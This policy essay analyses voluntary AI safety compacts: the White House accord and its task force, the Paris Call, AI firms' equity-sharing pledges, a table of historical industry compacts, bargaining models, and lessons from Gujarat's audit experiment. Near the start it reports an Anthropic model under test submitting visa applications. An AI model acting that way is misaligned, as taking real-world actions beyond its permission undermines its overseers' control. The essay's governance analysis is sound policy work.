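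In October the administration created the Super Intelligence Force, a task force led by Jay Clayton, the director of national intelligence. Its first action was to tell AI companies to report and fix any rogue behaviour immediately. This followed an incident in which, according to a State Department spokesman, an Anthropic model under test submitted visa applications. The task force's leaders warned that "delayed notification" and "inadequate corrective action" would "not be tolerated". Gold (2026), in *Trump AI directive sparks questions*, describes the directive as a rare attempt by this administration to exert more power over AI developers.

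This language was much stronger than anything in the accord, but the task force had no new law to back it. It did not discuss any new rules at its first official meeting, on 15 October, according to *Super Intelligence Force starts work with a 120-day clock* (Stan, 2026). California's SB 53 already requires large developers to report safety incidents, so a company that ignores the task force may face a clearer penalty from the state than from Washington. The federal government still has informal power over these companies because they want its contracts and goodwill. Tim Wu's argument for agency threats applies well here, since officials can demand reports now and decide which incidents a law should cover later, when they know more. The threat will lose its force if a company hides an incident and faces no consequences.

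The meeting also started a 120-day period, ending in mid-February 2027, for the task force to work out how the government should handle AI. Gold (2026) reports in *White House’s AI task force gets to work* that the task force commissioned a study of AI risks from the president's council of science advisers. The study will cover cybersecurity and critical infrastructure, biological and dual-use risks, and how to control models and hold someone accountable for them. Clayton and the national cyber director will run a working group on the accord. Emil Michael, a defence undersecretary, will build a system for companies to give early warning of breaches, hacks and jailbreaks (tricks that get a model to ignore its safeguards). If the system works, the government would learn about incidents directly from the companies and could use that information to judge whether the auditors are finding the right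 problems.

### Who directs the testing centre?

The government also has its own AI testing experts at the Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence (CAISSI), part of the Commerce Department. CAISSI could in principle provide the independent verification the accord lacks, because companies neither choose nor pay its staff.

On 8 November the Associated Press reported that a White House office had recently asked the centre's officials to report to it informally. The story, which PBS News carried as *Staff at U.S. center for AI safety* (2026), relied on unnamed sources and described concerns about the centre's independence. The request could have an innocent explanation, since the White House was setting up a task force on AI and needed technical advice quickly. A small centre inside a large department may also have more influence if it can speak to the president's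 staff directly.

But the White House also promotes American AI and has presented the accord as proof that the industry can police itself. A finding that a signatory's model is dangerous would embarrass both the company and the administration. Japan's nuclear regulator had a similar conflict of interest before Fukushima, when it belonged to the ministry that promoted nuclear power. Informal reporting makes the problem harder to detect, because there is no record of who gave an instruction or whether a finding changed after someone read it. American law limits private influence over nuclear licensing but has no equivalent protection for AI testing.

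### The Paris Call

Six weeks after the accord, a broader group of governments produced a rival text, the Élysée's *Paris Call for AI safety and security* (2026). On 9 November President Emmanuel Macron hosted around 50 political leaders, AI executives and researchers, in Paris and by video, and published the result.

Sources differ on the signatories. *Paris Declaration on AI safety and security* (Government of the Netherlands, 2026) lists nine governments (Bahrain, Canada, Finland, France, Japan, the Netherlands, Norway, Sierra Leone and the United Kingdom) and nine companies (Anthropic, Black Forest Labs, Cohere, Domyn, Hugging Face, Microsoft, Mistral AI, OpenAI and Synthesia). *AI firms sign Macron's Paris Call* (Stanciuc, 2026) leaves out Japan, Sierra Leone and the United Kingdom but adds a tenth company, Sakana AI.

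The United States, China, Google and Meta did not sign the Paris Call, although the US Treasury secretary, Scott Bessent, took part in the discussions. Only Anthropic and OpenAI signed both the Paris Call and the White House accord. Microsoft signed the Paris Call after declining to sign the accord, and Amazon is not listed as a signatory to either. Companies can therefore choose the pact that suits them.

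The first of the Paris Call's three commitments is to create a common framework for evaluating frontier models and managing their risks, with shared technical standards. The signatories would publish their non-sensitive findings in a standard format and set up a public collection of testing tools and results. This could make it possible to compare different companies' models, which is hard when every developer designs its own tests.

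The second concerns responsibility. Developers promise to disclose what their models can do and the known risks, and to build ways of shutting a model down, even during training or when only their own staff use it. Governments recognise that the law should make clear who is responsible if AI causes large-scale damage.

Under the third, governments, companies and researchers would share information about serious incidents and warn each other quickly. Governments would also give whistleblowers secure channels to raise concerns without fear of retaliation.

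| | White House accord | Paris Call |
|---|---|---|
| Outside checks | Each company hires its own auditor | Companies support independent evaluation "where appropriate" |
| Publication of findings | Not required | Non-sensitive findings, in a standard format |
| Ability to shut down a model | Not mentioned | Required, including in training and internal use |
| Incident reports | Not in the text, but the task force later demanded them | A commitment to share timely information |
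| Deadlines | December 2026 and January 2027, added later | None |

The Paris Call covers more than the accord but is vaguer about what anyone must do next. One passage commits the signatories to "strict compliance" with safety standards that national authorities establish or recognise, under those authorities' oversight and with independent evaluation. This would be demanding in a country with strict standards but has little effect where there are none. In a much softer passage addressed to developers, they support independent evaluation where it is "appropriate and proportionate to the risk", and only in ways consistent with their existing practices. A company that already limits what evaluators can see could read this as permission to continue doing so.

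Stanciuc reports that CeSIA, a French AI safety group, criticised the Paris Call as too weak, and notes that the call sets no shared limits on risk. The criticism seems fair, because a developer could share every warning, publish every test and still release a model that most of the other signatories consider too dangerous. On 21 September, over 20 countries, including Germany and Canada, had already asked for compulsory tests of the most advanced models, along with independent reviews, New Vision reports. France and the United Kingdom did not join them, and in November both signed a text that left much of the testing to the companies' judgement.

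### The case for a quick pact

The best argument for both agreements is that they already exist. Zuckerberg had the idea for the accord about a week before Trump signed it, while the Pandemic Agreement still lacks its annex on sharing pathogens and vaccines. A treaty on AI would need agreement between the United States and China, which have much more to lose from limits on AI than most countries did from sharing vaccines. By the time they agreed, the systems it covered might be obsolete, whereas a company that hires an auditor in December could find a flaw in January.

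In *The Joint Commitment on Frontier AI Is an Innovative Solution*, written for the libertarian Cato Institute, Londono (2026) makes a more cautious case for the accord. He considers it a positive step in many ways because it sets out a path toward a standard for self-regulation, but thinks it leaves other questions about governing frontier AI unanswered. Zuckerberg similarly defended the accord as "a start" and not the only thing the companies would ever do. Lawmakers could also learn from the mistakes of a voluntary audit's first year before making anything compulsory.

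Speed matters less if the companies do little with the time they save. They took two months to set any deadlines, and the first ones are for hiring people and writing plans. Governments can sign a pact while drafting a law, but the pact could remove the pressure to finish the law. Basu (2026) reports in *Trump's AI "constitution" crowns day of accelerating ambition* that Trump's adviser David Sacks celebrated the accord as if the companies had now accepted responsibility for safety, while Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, stressed that it was only a start.

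INPO shows that an industry can act quickly after a scare and build a lasting institution. But the utilities that founded it knew that their regulator could close a reactor, whereas neither the June order nor the White House accord gives any federal agency the power to stop a model's release.

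## AI: public support in exchange for shared gains

The government contributed to the White House accord mainly by holding back from regulating. A year earlier, *The AI Grand Bargain* (Buchanan and Collins, 2025) had proposed a much larger exchange. Buchanan and Collins, who had both worked on technology policy in Joe Biden's White House, argued that private money had given the United States its lead in AI, but that companies now needed help that only the government could provide or arrange.

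Electricity was the most pressing need. Anthropic estimated that AI in the United States would require 50 gigawatts of new power by 2028, about as much as Argentina uses. Companies would pay for the new plants and lines, and the government would speed up permits and grid connections. The government would also admit more foreign scientists, since a Georgetown University study found that 70% of the country's top AI researchers were born abroad. It would help companies protect their models from foreign spies, for example by sharing intelligence about hacking attempts.

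In return, companies would help the armed forces and intelligence agencies use AI. They would also explain the technology to officials, who may soon have to weigh its benefits against dangers such as engineered diseases or mass unemployment. Both sides would expand the voluntary safety tests that companies already ran with the Commerce Department's testing centre.

Buchanan discloses in the article that he advises AI and cybersecurity companies, including Anthropic. Anthropic would benefit from faster permits, and the article relies on the company's estimate of how much power AI needs. The estimate may be right, but a government negotiating such a deal would want a forecast from someone with less to gain.

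The article leaves out what would happen if a company took the help and then refused a test. Buchanan and Collins expect "constant renegotiation", which is sensible because the technology changes so fast. But the government would be renegotiating from a weaker position, because it cannot take back a transmission line, while a company can stop cooperating at any time. It would help to make the support conditional, for instance by offering a faster grid connection only to companies that give government testers access to each new model.

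They suggest that AI should develop as American railroads did in the 1800s, when private companies did most of the building and the government set requirements for air brakes and couplings. Those requirements were compulsory, whereas the safety tests in the proposed AI bargain would be voluntary.

The bargain also has no benefit-sharing term. The public would gain from a stronger economy and better defence but would have no claim on the companies' profits. In 2026 several AI executives offered terms of that kind.

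### Three offers to share the gains

*AI takes on great experiment in self-rule* (VandeHei and Allen, 2026) sorts the offers by who would control the wealth. Anthropic would keep control, Sam Altman of OpenAI would give it to the government, and Elon Musk would give shares directly to children.

On 18 October, shortly before it sold shares to the public, Anthropic promised 5% of its shares to a new Anthropic Public Benefit Fund. *Investing in the public benefit* (Anthropic, 2026) suggested that the fund might make large donations to charities or directly pay particular groups, such as workers who lose out because of AI. It also said that the fund's shares would not pay for lobbying or political giving.

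Anthropic has already transferred 846,840,960 shares to the fund, but the fund is a company that Anthropic wholly owns. According to Anthropic's registration statement, quoted in Token Runner's *Five Percent, If* (2026), the shares do not count as outstanding for accounting purposes while the subsidiary holds them. The public therefore receives nothing until the fund gives something away, and Anthropic has set no date or minimum amount for such gifts.

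For now, Anthropic's board decides what the fund pays out. Four managers will take over once the board approves a separate governance structure, according to 日本時事新聞's *米アンソロピック、株式5％を「公益基金」に拠出* (2026), a Japanese report on the final prospectus. Three are Anthropic co-founders Dario Amodei, Daniela Amodei and Jack Clark. The fourth, Neil Buddy Shah, chairs the Long-Term Benefit Trust, which elects most of Anthropic's directors and is meant to keep the company to its mission.

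The board may, but does not have to, add up to 2% of the company's shares to the fund when the share price reaches $124.50, which is 50% above the $83 at which Anthropic first sold them, and again after each further rise of 50%. The price must close above the threshold on at least 90 of the previous 120 trading days, so a brief spike would not count.

Anthropic says that roughly 20% of its shares will go to the public good. Most of that comes from older promises, including its co-founders' pledge to donate 80% of their holdings. Anthropic warns investors in its prospectus that the founders can revoke this pledge and have no legal duty to carry it out. A programme that matches employees' donations already accounted for $2.1 billion in expenses in the first nine months of 2026.

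Altman has proposed that OpenAI give 5% of its equity to a public fund, and he wants every other leading American developer to do the same, according to Tom's Hardware's *OpenAI mulling giving US gov't a 5% stake in the company*. The fund would be modeled on the Alaska Permanent Fund, which pays state residents a yearly dividend from oil wealth. Altman first suggested the idea to the Trump administration in 2025, and President Trump confirmed in June 2026 that talks were under way, Asianet Newsable reports. The plan is still preliminary and would probably need approval from Congress.

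Musk answered Anthropic's announcement by urging it to give shares directly to the public. He then pledged one share of his rocket and AI company, SpaceX, to every American child. In late November he doubled the pledge to two shares, worth about $18 billion in all (Berkowitz, 2026, *Musk makes $18 billion SpaceX stock pledge for every kid in America*). The shares would go into Trump Accounts, which are tax-advantaged investment accounts for children.

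SpaceX will issue new shares to cover half of the gift, which slightly reduces every existing investor's portion of the company. According to *Elon Musk vows a SpaceX share for 'all kids in America'* (Lin, 2026), Musk will supply the other half only after June 2027, when he becomes free to dispose of his shares.

It is also unclear how many children will benefit. Open Magazine's *SpaceX to Give One Share to Millions of US Children* describes a gift to every *active* account. *Trump Says Musk Is Giving SpaceX Stock To Millions Of Kids* (Tiarsmith, 2026) reported in October that the government had opened about 60 million accounts automatically, but families claimed fewer than 1% of them in the first week. In December, SpaceX still had not said whether unclaimed accounts would count, according to *Elon Musk urges parents to claim their kids' Trump Accounts* (Tronco, 2026).

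Two shares were worth about $255, so if only 600,000 accounts received them, the gift would total $153 million, less than 1% of the advertised $18 billion. The real figure should be much higher, because other families had opened accounts themselves and more will claim theirs now that the accounts include free stock.

| Offer | Who would control the shares | Can anyone enforce it? |
|---|---|---|
| Anthropic's fund | Anthropic's board, then four managers, three of them co-founders | Anthropic has moved the first 5%, but nobody outside can demand a payout or a further contribution |
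| Altman's public fund | The federal government | Not yet, though a law or signed contract could make it binding |
| Musk's gift | Each child, through a Trump Account | Probably not before delivery, because American courts rarely enforce a promise to make a gift |

Of the three, only Altman's would be a compact, since the others require nothing from the government. It is also the least advanced. Musk's gift would be the hardest to take back, because once a share is in a child's account, neither SpaceX nor a later government can easily redirect it. But it would not help an adult who loses a job to AI, whereas Anthropic's fund could if its managers chose to.

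### What 5% would be worth

OpenAI's investors valued the company at $852 billion in March 2026. VandeHei and Allen used a hypothetical valuation of $2 trillion for Anthropic. The table shows what a 5% stake would be worth at each valuation, and what each person would receive if a fund paid out 4% of its value every year to about 340 million Americans.

| Company valuation | Value of 5% | Yearly payout at 4% | Per American, per year |
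|---|---|---|---|
| $852 billion | $42.6 billion | $1.7 billion | $5 |
| $2 trillion | $100 billion | $4 billion | $12 |

These are small sums for a household. Even if five companies worth $2 trillion each took part, a family of four would receive about $235 a year. The money could help each recipient much more if it went to a smaller group. For example, a payout of $4 billion would give 200,000 displaced workers $20,000 each.

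The shares could become far more valuable if AI takes over a large part of the economy. A percentage stake suits that uncertainty well, as does a reserved percentage of future vaccines. But a stake can also lose value. Musk's first pledge of one share per child was worth $10.5 billion in October. Five weeks later, two shares per child were worth only $18 billion, which implies that the share price had fallen.

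Senator Bernie Sanders has argued for a much larger public share, closer to half. David Sacks, the former White House AI adviser, called government equity a "stupidity tax" and warned of nationalisation, according to Ma (2026), *Former AI czar calls Sanders’ proposal for government equity a ‘stupidity tax’*. A company that expected to give up half its equity might also find it harder to raise money for new data centres.

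Taxation would share AI's gains without relying on companies' generosity. Fortune (2026) reports that Dario Amodei has suggested financing a universal basic income through taxes on "relevant companies" or a higher capital gains tax. A company could not revoke a tax or choose who received the money. But Congress would have to pass the tax, whereas Anthropic could set up its fund without a new law.

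### OpenAI's undertakings and the Intel stake

OpenAI has already accepted duties that public officials can enforce. It began as a non-profit, and in 2025 it wanted to reorganise its business arm to raise money more easily. The attorneys general of Delaware, where OpenAI is incorporated, and California, where it is based, oversee charities and could have gone to court to stop the change. In October 2025 they agreed not to oppose it in exchange for commitments from OpenAI.

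The non-profit, now called the OpenAI Foundation, kept the power to appoint and remove the business's directors. It also received about 26% of the business, more than five times the stake Altman has discussed giving the government. On safety and security, the directors must consider OpenAI's mission and not shareholders' returns. The foundation's safety committee can stop the release of a model.

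The background threat was credible because OpenAI needed the reorganisation and two officials could delay it. The officials had the most bargaining power before they agreed, but they can still sue if OpenAI breaks its commitments. The committee offers less protection than it appears to, since most of the foundation's directors also sat on the board of the business. A director who votes to delay a model in one role may have to explain the lost revenue in the other.

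Such guardians can lose, as the ice cream maker Ben & Jerry's shows. It had an independent board to protect its social mission after the consumer goods company Unilever bought it. Fortune (2026) reports that Unilever still removed Ben & Jerry's chief executive during a dispute over political issues, and later spun off its ice cream businesses. OpenAI's guardians have more support because two attorneys general back the terms, but those officials can act on a breach only if they learn of it.

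The federal government also got equity in the chip maker Intel rather than a promise. In August 2025 it agreed to take about 10% of the company, mostly in return for grants it had already awarded. Taxpayers would therefore gain if Intel recovered, whereas an ordinary grant, like most of the government's vaccine contracts, would have given them no share in later profits.

But the government gave up most of the influence that a large shareholder would normally want. Intel announced that the government would have no board seat or special right to information, and would vote with the board on most matters. The government can enforce its ownership rights, but they do not let it direct Intel toward any particular social goal.

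### Who pays for the power lines?

Buchanan and Collins wanted companies, not citizens, to pay for AI's electricity. In 2026, data-centre companies pledged to cover these costs. Whether they do will depend largely on state utility commissions, which approve the rates most American households and businesses pay.

Suppose a utility spends $500 million on a power line and a substation for one data centre, and plans to recover the money over 20 years. If the data centre closes after five years, the utility will not have recovered most of the money and will probably ask its other customers to pay. A public pledge does not protect those customers, but a contract can if it commits the data centre to minimum payments for the full 20 years or to a large fee for leaving early.

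The commission could require such terms before the utility starts building, and refuse to let it pass the remaining cost to households. This makes the electricity promise easier to enforce than most promises about AI, because a regulator with the necessary powers already exists. Indirect costs are harder to deal with. If many data centres push up the wholesale price of power, everyone's bill rises, and nobody can say exactly how much each company owes.

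The Commerce Department's *The AI Prosperity Compact* is much vaguer. Its signatories promise to invest in training workers for an economy with more AI, "on a voluntary basis". The published text names no companies and has a blank space for the signatory's name. It doesn't specify an amount of money, a deadline or a number of workers to train, so a company could honour it by offering its staff a single course. Despite its title, it is a unilateral pledge, because no government promises anything in return.

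### When the regulator owns shares

Altman's plan would give the government a financial reason to want OpenAI to succeed. News of the 5% proposal came days after Washington delayed the release of OpenAI's GPT-5.6, according to Tom's Hardware. Owning the stake would give the government a vested interest the next time it considered limiting a model, as Axios' *OpenAI courts Trump administration as its latest investor* (2026) points out. At the March valuation, a delay that cut OpenAI's value by 10% would cost the public fund about $4.3 billion, and if the fund paid dividends, voters would notice the loss too.

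Governments already face a milder form of this conflict. They tax company profits, so they earn less when they restrict a profitable business. They still regulate cigarettes, which bring in a lot of tax, and Britain has promoted electric cars despite its revenue from fossil fuels. Ownership does not rule out strict regulation either.

A stake in one developer gives the government a reason to prefer it to its rivals, whereas a tax applies to every company. Officials might test a competitor's model more harshly or steer contracts toward the company the government partly owns. In early August 2025, Trump called for Intel's chief executive to resign, but he became a supporter of the company once the government had its stake. Altman's proposal that all the leading developers contribute to the fund would reduce favouritism among them, but it would leave out smaller companies and give the government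 an interest in rapid growth across the whole industry.

The usual remedy is to separate the conflicting roles, as the United States and Japan eventually did for nuclear power. An AI fund could have its own managers, with no say over safety tests and no contact with the people who run the tests. The president and members of Congress would still face the pressure, because they answer for both the dividends and the safety rules.

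Supporters of public ownership can reply that a shareholder learns things an outsider does not and can vote against a reckless plan. This could narrow the gap between what officials and developers know. But it conflicts with the remedy of keeping the fund separate from the regulator. Fund managers who pass inside information to the regulator and vote on safety are no longer passive investors. If they do neither, the public gets a financial return but no extra information or influence over safety.

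A stake may not bring votes. According to Zinner's *Anthropic After the IPO* (2026), Amazon owned 14.6% of Anthropic and Google 13.4% after its listing, both in Class N shares, which have no general vote. The fund's 5% is in the same class. Under Anthropic's *Form S-1 Registration Statement* (2026), these shares generally become voting shares when an unrelated party acquires them, so a government that received some could vote. It would still lose to the co-founders on any ordinary question, because a single special share gives them 50.1% of the general vote. The co-founders do not control the whole board, because the Long-Term Benefit Trust elects four of the seven directors, but the Trust's existing trustees choose new trustees.

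Anthropic's suppliers protect themselves mainly through contracts. The chip maker AMD, for example, agreed to buy up to $5 billion of Anthropic's stock in stages, as the delivery and use of AMD's chips reached agreed milestones. A government could also provide support in stages, without taking ownership, and release each part only after a developer had given inspectors the access it promised.

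## What separated effective compacts from hollow ones

Few governments have tied their side of a compact to results as closely as AMD tied its purchases of Anthropic's shares. The table compares fifteen compacts, from AT&T's 1913 letter to the 2026 White House accord. The baseline column gives the best available comparison for judging each compact's effect, which researchers often found only years later.

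| Compact | Background threat | Measurable target | Best baseline | Verification | Sanction | Coverage | Revision rules | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| AT&T's Kingsbury letter, 1913 | Antitrust suits, public ownership | No more buying of rivals | AT&T's earlier purchases | None | Prosecution could resume | One dominant firm | None; officials loosened it | Fewer purchases for about three years; connection terms hollow |
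| AT&T decree, 1956 | Lawsuit to break it up | Free licences for existing patents | Matching patents of other firms | Applicants would notice a refusal | Court order | One dominant firm | Through the court | More innovation outside telecoms |
| Smog patent-sharing, 1955 | Weak at first | None | None | None | None | Nearly all American car makers | None | Less reason to be first |
| US car research partnership, 1993 | Loss of funding | 80 miles per gallon, as a goal | None | Yearly outside review | None | Three car makers | None with any force | Useful parts, no affordable car |
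| European car pledge, 1998 | A law, with excuses allowed | 140 grams by 2008, for the whole industry | Earlier trend | Commission and industry jointly | A law for everyone | European makers, with parallel Asian pledges | Review in 2003 | Missed by about 13 grams |
| INPO, 1979 | Closure after another accident | Grades from 1 to 5 | None, since everyone joined | Inspectors the industry pays | Embarrassment, insurance costs, the regulator | Every reactor owner | INPO sets its own methods | Probably helped |
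| 33/50, 1991 | Bad publicity | Half of 1988 releases by 1995 | Firms outside | Compulsory public reports by firms | None | Firms that chose to join | Fixed end date | Some extra cuts, fewer than the headline |
| Responsible Care, 1989 | Public anger | None for pollution | Other chemical firms | Self-assessment | Expulsion, never used | Trade association members | Industry tightened it later | No faster progress |
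| Danish energy agreements, 1990s | Full carbon tax | Savings found in each firm's audit | Firms that did not sign | Auditor the firm pays | Full tax and back taxes | Energy-intensive firms | – | Better efficiency, perhaps overstated |
| British energy agreements, 2001 | Full energy tax | Yes, often easy | Similar plants paying the tax | Reports from industry | Lost discount, unless the whole industry met its target | Eligible plants | Replaced in 2013 | Saved less electricity than the tax |
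| British energy agreements, 2013 | Full energy tax | Yes, tougher | Similar sites paying the tax | Official reporting | Fee for excess emissions | Eligible sites | Fixed phases | 4 to 11% less electricity, on a disputed baseline |
| Moderna's contract, 2020 | Loss of the order | Doses, with a bonus for early authorisation | Pfizer, roughly | Drug regulators | Lower price, cancellation | One firm | Options on more doses | On time; no limit on later prices |
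| White House AI commitments, 2023 | A law nobody had written | Mostly vague | None | None | None | 7 companies, later 16 | Last until regulation | Average score 53%, cause unknown |
| Seoul AI commitments, 2024 | Embarrassment, possible laws | Publish a framework by February 2025 | Policies published earlier | Anyone could look | None | 16 companies, later 20 | Companies revise their own | 12 of 20 published |
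| White House accord, 2026 | Weak | Dates for hiring and meetings | None yet | Auditor the company hires | None | Six companies | Regular meetings | Too early to tell |

The table leaves out the government's August 2026 framework for testing AI models. The White House had no plans to publish it, according to *‘Baffling’: White House won’t publicly release AI model evaluation framework* (Forlini, 2026).

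### What the better compacts share

None of the fifteen compacts is a complete success. The best results came from AT&T's free patents, Moderna's contract, the Danish agreements and, if its evaluation is right, Britain's 2013 scheme. The clearest difference between these four and the weaker compacts is that a firm that fell short would lose something itself, whatever its competitors did. Moderna would have earned $3 less per dose if its vaccine had been late, and a Danish firm that fell short would have owed back taxes. European car makers and the plants in Britain's 2001 scheme also faced a threat and had numerical targets, but a good result for the group protected companies that had done little.

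The 33/50 programme was an exception, having some effect without any sanction. Compulsory reporting probably helped, since it would expose a member that went on polluting. Innes and Sam note that the Environmental Protection Agency's later Performance Track programme openly offered rewards, including less frequent reporting and more flexible air permits. The agency could therefore penalise members by withdrawing those rewards.

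Measurable targets appear in failed compacts as often as in successful ones. A measurable target does not make a firm act, but without one nobody can calculate a fee or show that a promise has been broken. Broad coverage does not guarantee success either. Nearly every American car maker joined the smog agreement, which failed, and every reactor owner joined INPO, which succeeded. Including the whole industry strengthened the existing incentive, which was for car makers to wait and for reactor owners to take care.

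There are too few cases to judge whether independent verification backed by a penalty makes a compact effective. Moderna's contract is the clearest example, because the company could neither choose nor pay off the regulators who decided whether its vaccine was fit to use. The effect of revision rules is also hard to judge, because most of the compacts either had none or never tested them.

The table also can't show which feature made a compact effective, because a government in a strong position can obtain a clear target, an outside check and a penalty together, while a weak one may get none. Lyon (2000), in *Self-Regulation, Taxation and Public Voluntary Environmental Agreements*, suggests that voluntary programmes may be weak tools that governments use when political opposition rules out a tax. If so, some hollow compacts failed because the government had little bargaining power, and better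 drafting would not have made them effective.

### Bargaining under the threat of a law

*Voluntary Environmental Agreements* (Segerson and Miceli, 1998) models a regulator and a firm negotiating how much pollution the firm will cut, when both know that a law may follow if the talks fail. The same reasoning applies to any costly precaution, such as testing an AI model before release.

Suppose a law would require 10 units of precaution and cost firms 120. Without a deal, the law will pass with probability *p*. Firms can take precautions more cheaply when they choose their own methods. Voluntary precaution of *a* units costs them *a*², so 10 units would cost 100 instead of 120.

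Firms compare the cost of a deal with the average cost of refusing one, which is 120*p*, so they will accept any amount up to the square root of 120*p*. If the law has an even chance, refusing costs them 60 on average, and they will agree to at most about 7.7 units. If it has only a one in ten chance, refusing costs 12 on average, and they will agree to at most about 3.5 units.

The government has a limit too. If it counts only expected precaution, waiting for the law is worth 10*p* units, so it should refuse any offer below that. *Negotiating a Voluntary Agreement when Firms Self-Regulate* (Fleckinger and Glachant, 2010) derives both limits in a more general model.

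| Chance of a law | Least the government should accept | Halfway | Most that firms will accept |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 in 10 | 1 unit | 2.2 units | 3.5 units |
| 1 in 2 | 5 units | 6.4 units | 7.7 units |
| 5 in 6 | 8.3 units | 9.2 units | 10 units |

Bargaining power determines where the two sides settle between the limits. If a minister needs an announcement before a summit and the companies can wait, the two sides will settle near the lower limit. Officials do better when a company needs something soon, as OpenAI did when it wanted to reorganise. If neither side has an advantage, they may split the difference.

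In this example, the chance of a law matters more than skill in negotiation. A government that bargains as badly as possible still gets 5 units if the chance is one in two, while a government that bargains perfectly gets only 3.5 if the chance is one in ten. Segerson and Miceli's earlier working paper, *Voluntary Approaches to Environmental Protection* (1997), found that a greater chance of legislation generally leads to larger cuts in pollution. A high enough chance makes the ideal level of cuts possible but does not guarantee it. If the ideal in this example is 10 units, firms will accept it once the chance of a law reaches five in six.

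A compact at the lower limit can be hollow even if every firm keeps its promise. At even odds, the government would get 5 units on average without a deal, so a deal for 5 units adds nothing. The firms still gain, because they pay 25 instead of an expected 60.

A government might reasonably accept even less. Fleckinger and Glachant point out that a deal is certain and saves officials the effort of getting a law passed. If officials value that effort at one unit of precaution, the least they would accept falls from 5 units to 4 when the law has an even chance of passing, and from 1 to zero when it has a one in ten chance. They could then sign a deal that requires almost nothing and honestly believe they had made the right choice.

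### What the model leaves out

Real officials, unlike those in the example, often have to guess what precaution costs. If they guess twice the true cost, they will expect firms to accept at most 5.5 units when the firms would have accepted 7.7. Something like this may have happened when Britain set its easy energy targets in 2001.

The basic model also has only one firm, or one representative for an industry. Segerson and Miceli found that free-riding can make an agreement less likely when there are several firms. Dawson and Segerson (2000), in *Voluntary Agreements with Industries*, found that some firms still have a reason to join if the alternative is a tax on everyone, and the rest can then avoid the tax without joining. Manzini (2000), in *A Bargaining Model of Voluntary Environmental Agreements*, found that the firm most opposed to controls largely determines the outcome. Mark Zuckerberg's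 aim of an accord that the whole AI industry could accept could face the same problem.

A regulator can limit this by setting the environmental target before inviting polluters to join, rather than negotiating it with them. Segerson and Wu (2006) note that Segerson and Miceli do not consider this approach. The Dutch chemical covenant worked in much this way.

Another assumption is that firms keep their promises. A firm that promised 7 units when a law had even odds of passing must spend 49 to keep its word. If a new government then cuts the chance of a law to one in ten, breaking the promise costs only 12 on average. The companies that made commitments to President Biden saw the threat weaken in this way when his successor revoked the executive order on AI. Glachant (2004), in *Voluntary agreements under endogenous legislative threats and imperfect enforcement*, studied promises that are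 not legally binding, in a model where polluters also lobby the legislature. He found that they never achieve the ideal result but can still be more efficient than legislation.

Segerson and Miceli also treat the chance of a law as fixed, but firms can lower it by lobbying or by voluntarily taking a little precaution before talks begin. If firms took 2 units of precaution on their own, for example, the law would add 8 units instead of 10, so officials would have less reason to fight for it. If the chance of a law then fell from 0.5 to 0.3, the range for a deal would drop from 5–7.7 units to 4.4–6.2. The public could end up with less precaution because the firms volunteered.

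Fleckinger and Glachant conclude that early self-regulation leaves society worse off if a negotiated agreement follows, but better off if the government can only legislate. This harm arises only if officials' effort affects the chance that a law passes. If their effort affects only how strict the law would be, self-regulation makes no difference to society. Company safety frameworks that precede a negotiation may therefore be useful in themselves but still weaken the eventual deal.

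### What happened when factories stopped choosing their auditors

A threat does little if nobody finds out that a firm has broken its promise. Since 1996 the Indian state of Gujarat has required heavily polluting factories to submit a yearly environmental audit. Each factory hires and pays an auditor, who visits three times a year to measure pollution and sends the results to the factory and the state regulator.

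Many auditors were probably not taking all the measurements, even though the safeguards looked strict. Audit teams had to renew their certification every two years, no audit firm could check the same factory for more than three years in a row, and auditors could lose their licence for false reports. But factories paid an average of about 24,000 rupees for an audit, while a proper one at a textile plant cost roughly 40,000.

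Duflo, Greenstone and colleagues (2013), in *Truth-Telling by Third-Party Auditors and the Response of Polluting Firms*, worked with the regulator to test a different system. They studied 473 factories around the cities of Ahmedabad and Surat and randomly put about half of them under new rules for two years:

- The researchers assigned each factory an auditor at random, and the factory had to use that auditor.
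- A common fund paid auditors a flat 45,000 rupees, enough to cover the work and leave a small profit.
- Staff from engineering colleges made unannounced visits to repeat 20% of the readings, usually within a couple of weeks.
- In the second year, the more accurate half of the auditors earned 52,500 rupees per audit and the least accurate quarter earned 35,000.

Under the old rules, auditors reported that 7% of factories exceeded the legal limit for particles in smoke. When the colleges repeated the measurements, 59% of the readings were over it. Most of the auditors' figures were just below the limit, where they were unlikely to attract attention. Across all pollutants, auditors falsely passed about 29% of readings.

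The new rules cut false passes by about 80%. Audit firms that worked under both systems at the same time reported more honestly under the new one, so the improvement wasn't just a result of the experiment attracting better auditors.

Pollution also fell by 0.21 standard deviations (a measure of how widely readings vary between factories). A few extremely dirty factories in the comparison group account for part of the difference. The improvement came mainly from cleaner wastewater at the worst polluters, and the share of readings within the legal limits barely changed.

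The regulator's habits help explain why. Officials threatened to close a factory or cut off its power more than 70% of the time when it exceeded a limit more than tenfold, but less than 10% of the time when the excess was less than 50%. So a factory slightly over the limit had little to fear from an honest report.

Duflo and colleagues tested the changes as a package, so they could not measure the effect of randomly assigning auditors on its own. Reported pollution jumped when the accuracy bonuses began, which suggests that the bonuses helped, but the researchers had not randomised them separately. Over time, the people who repeated the readings might also start to collude with the auditors. The researchers tentatively estimate that the new system cost about $1,300 per factory and brought benefits of about $7,300.

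### Lessons for AI auditors

Under the White House accord, AI companies choose their auditors much as Gujarat's factories did before the experiment, but with fewer safeguards. An AI auditor could please a client without inventing data, by testing only the easy cases or by accepting the company's description of a control instead of trying to bypass it.

AI auditors may still prove more honest than Gujarat's were, because if only a few firms can do the work, each has a valuable reputation to protect. Duflo and colleagues accept that a concentrated market can encourage better audits, but add that recent American experience suggests concentration does not keep reports reliable without government oversight.

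The six companies could instead pay into a common fund, and an outside body could assign the auditors and pay them from it. Changing auditors every year would probably be a mistake, because they need time to learn how a developer's systems work. Duflo and colleagues suggest longer assignments in such cases. A second team could also repeat a sample of the tests on the same version of a model. There is no agreed unit for the strength of an AI safeguard, as there is for the concentration of a pollutant in water, so two honest teams might disagree, but repeating the tests would still expose an auditor who had never run them.

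Honest audits would not be enough, however. The factories that cleaned up were the ones most likely to face a severe penalty. But the accord sets no penalty for a bad audit result, so a board could read an accurate and alarming report and release the model anyway.

### Precise promises about a fast-changing technology

Wang and colleagues recommend that a commitment state both its goal and the evidence that would show a company had met it. They also want commitments to fit each company's role, so that a firm that doesn't develop models doesn't promise to protect model weights. But precise terms can become outdated, as rules based on training compute did. Vague terms last longer, but only because they postpone the dispute over what they require, as NIH's reasonable-pricing clause did.

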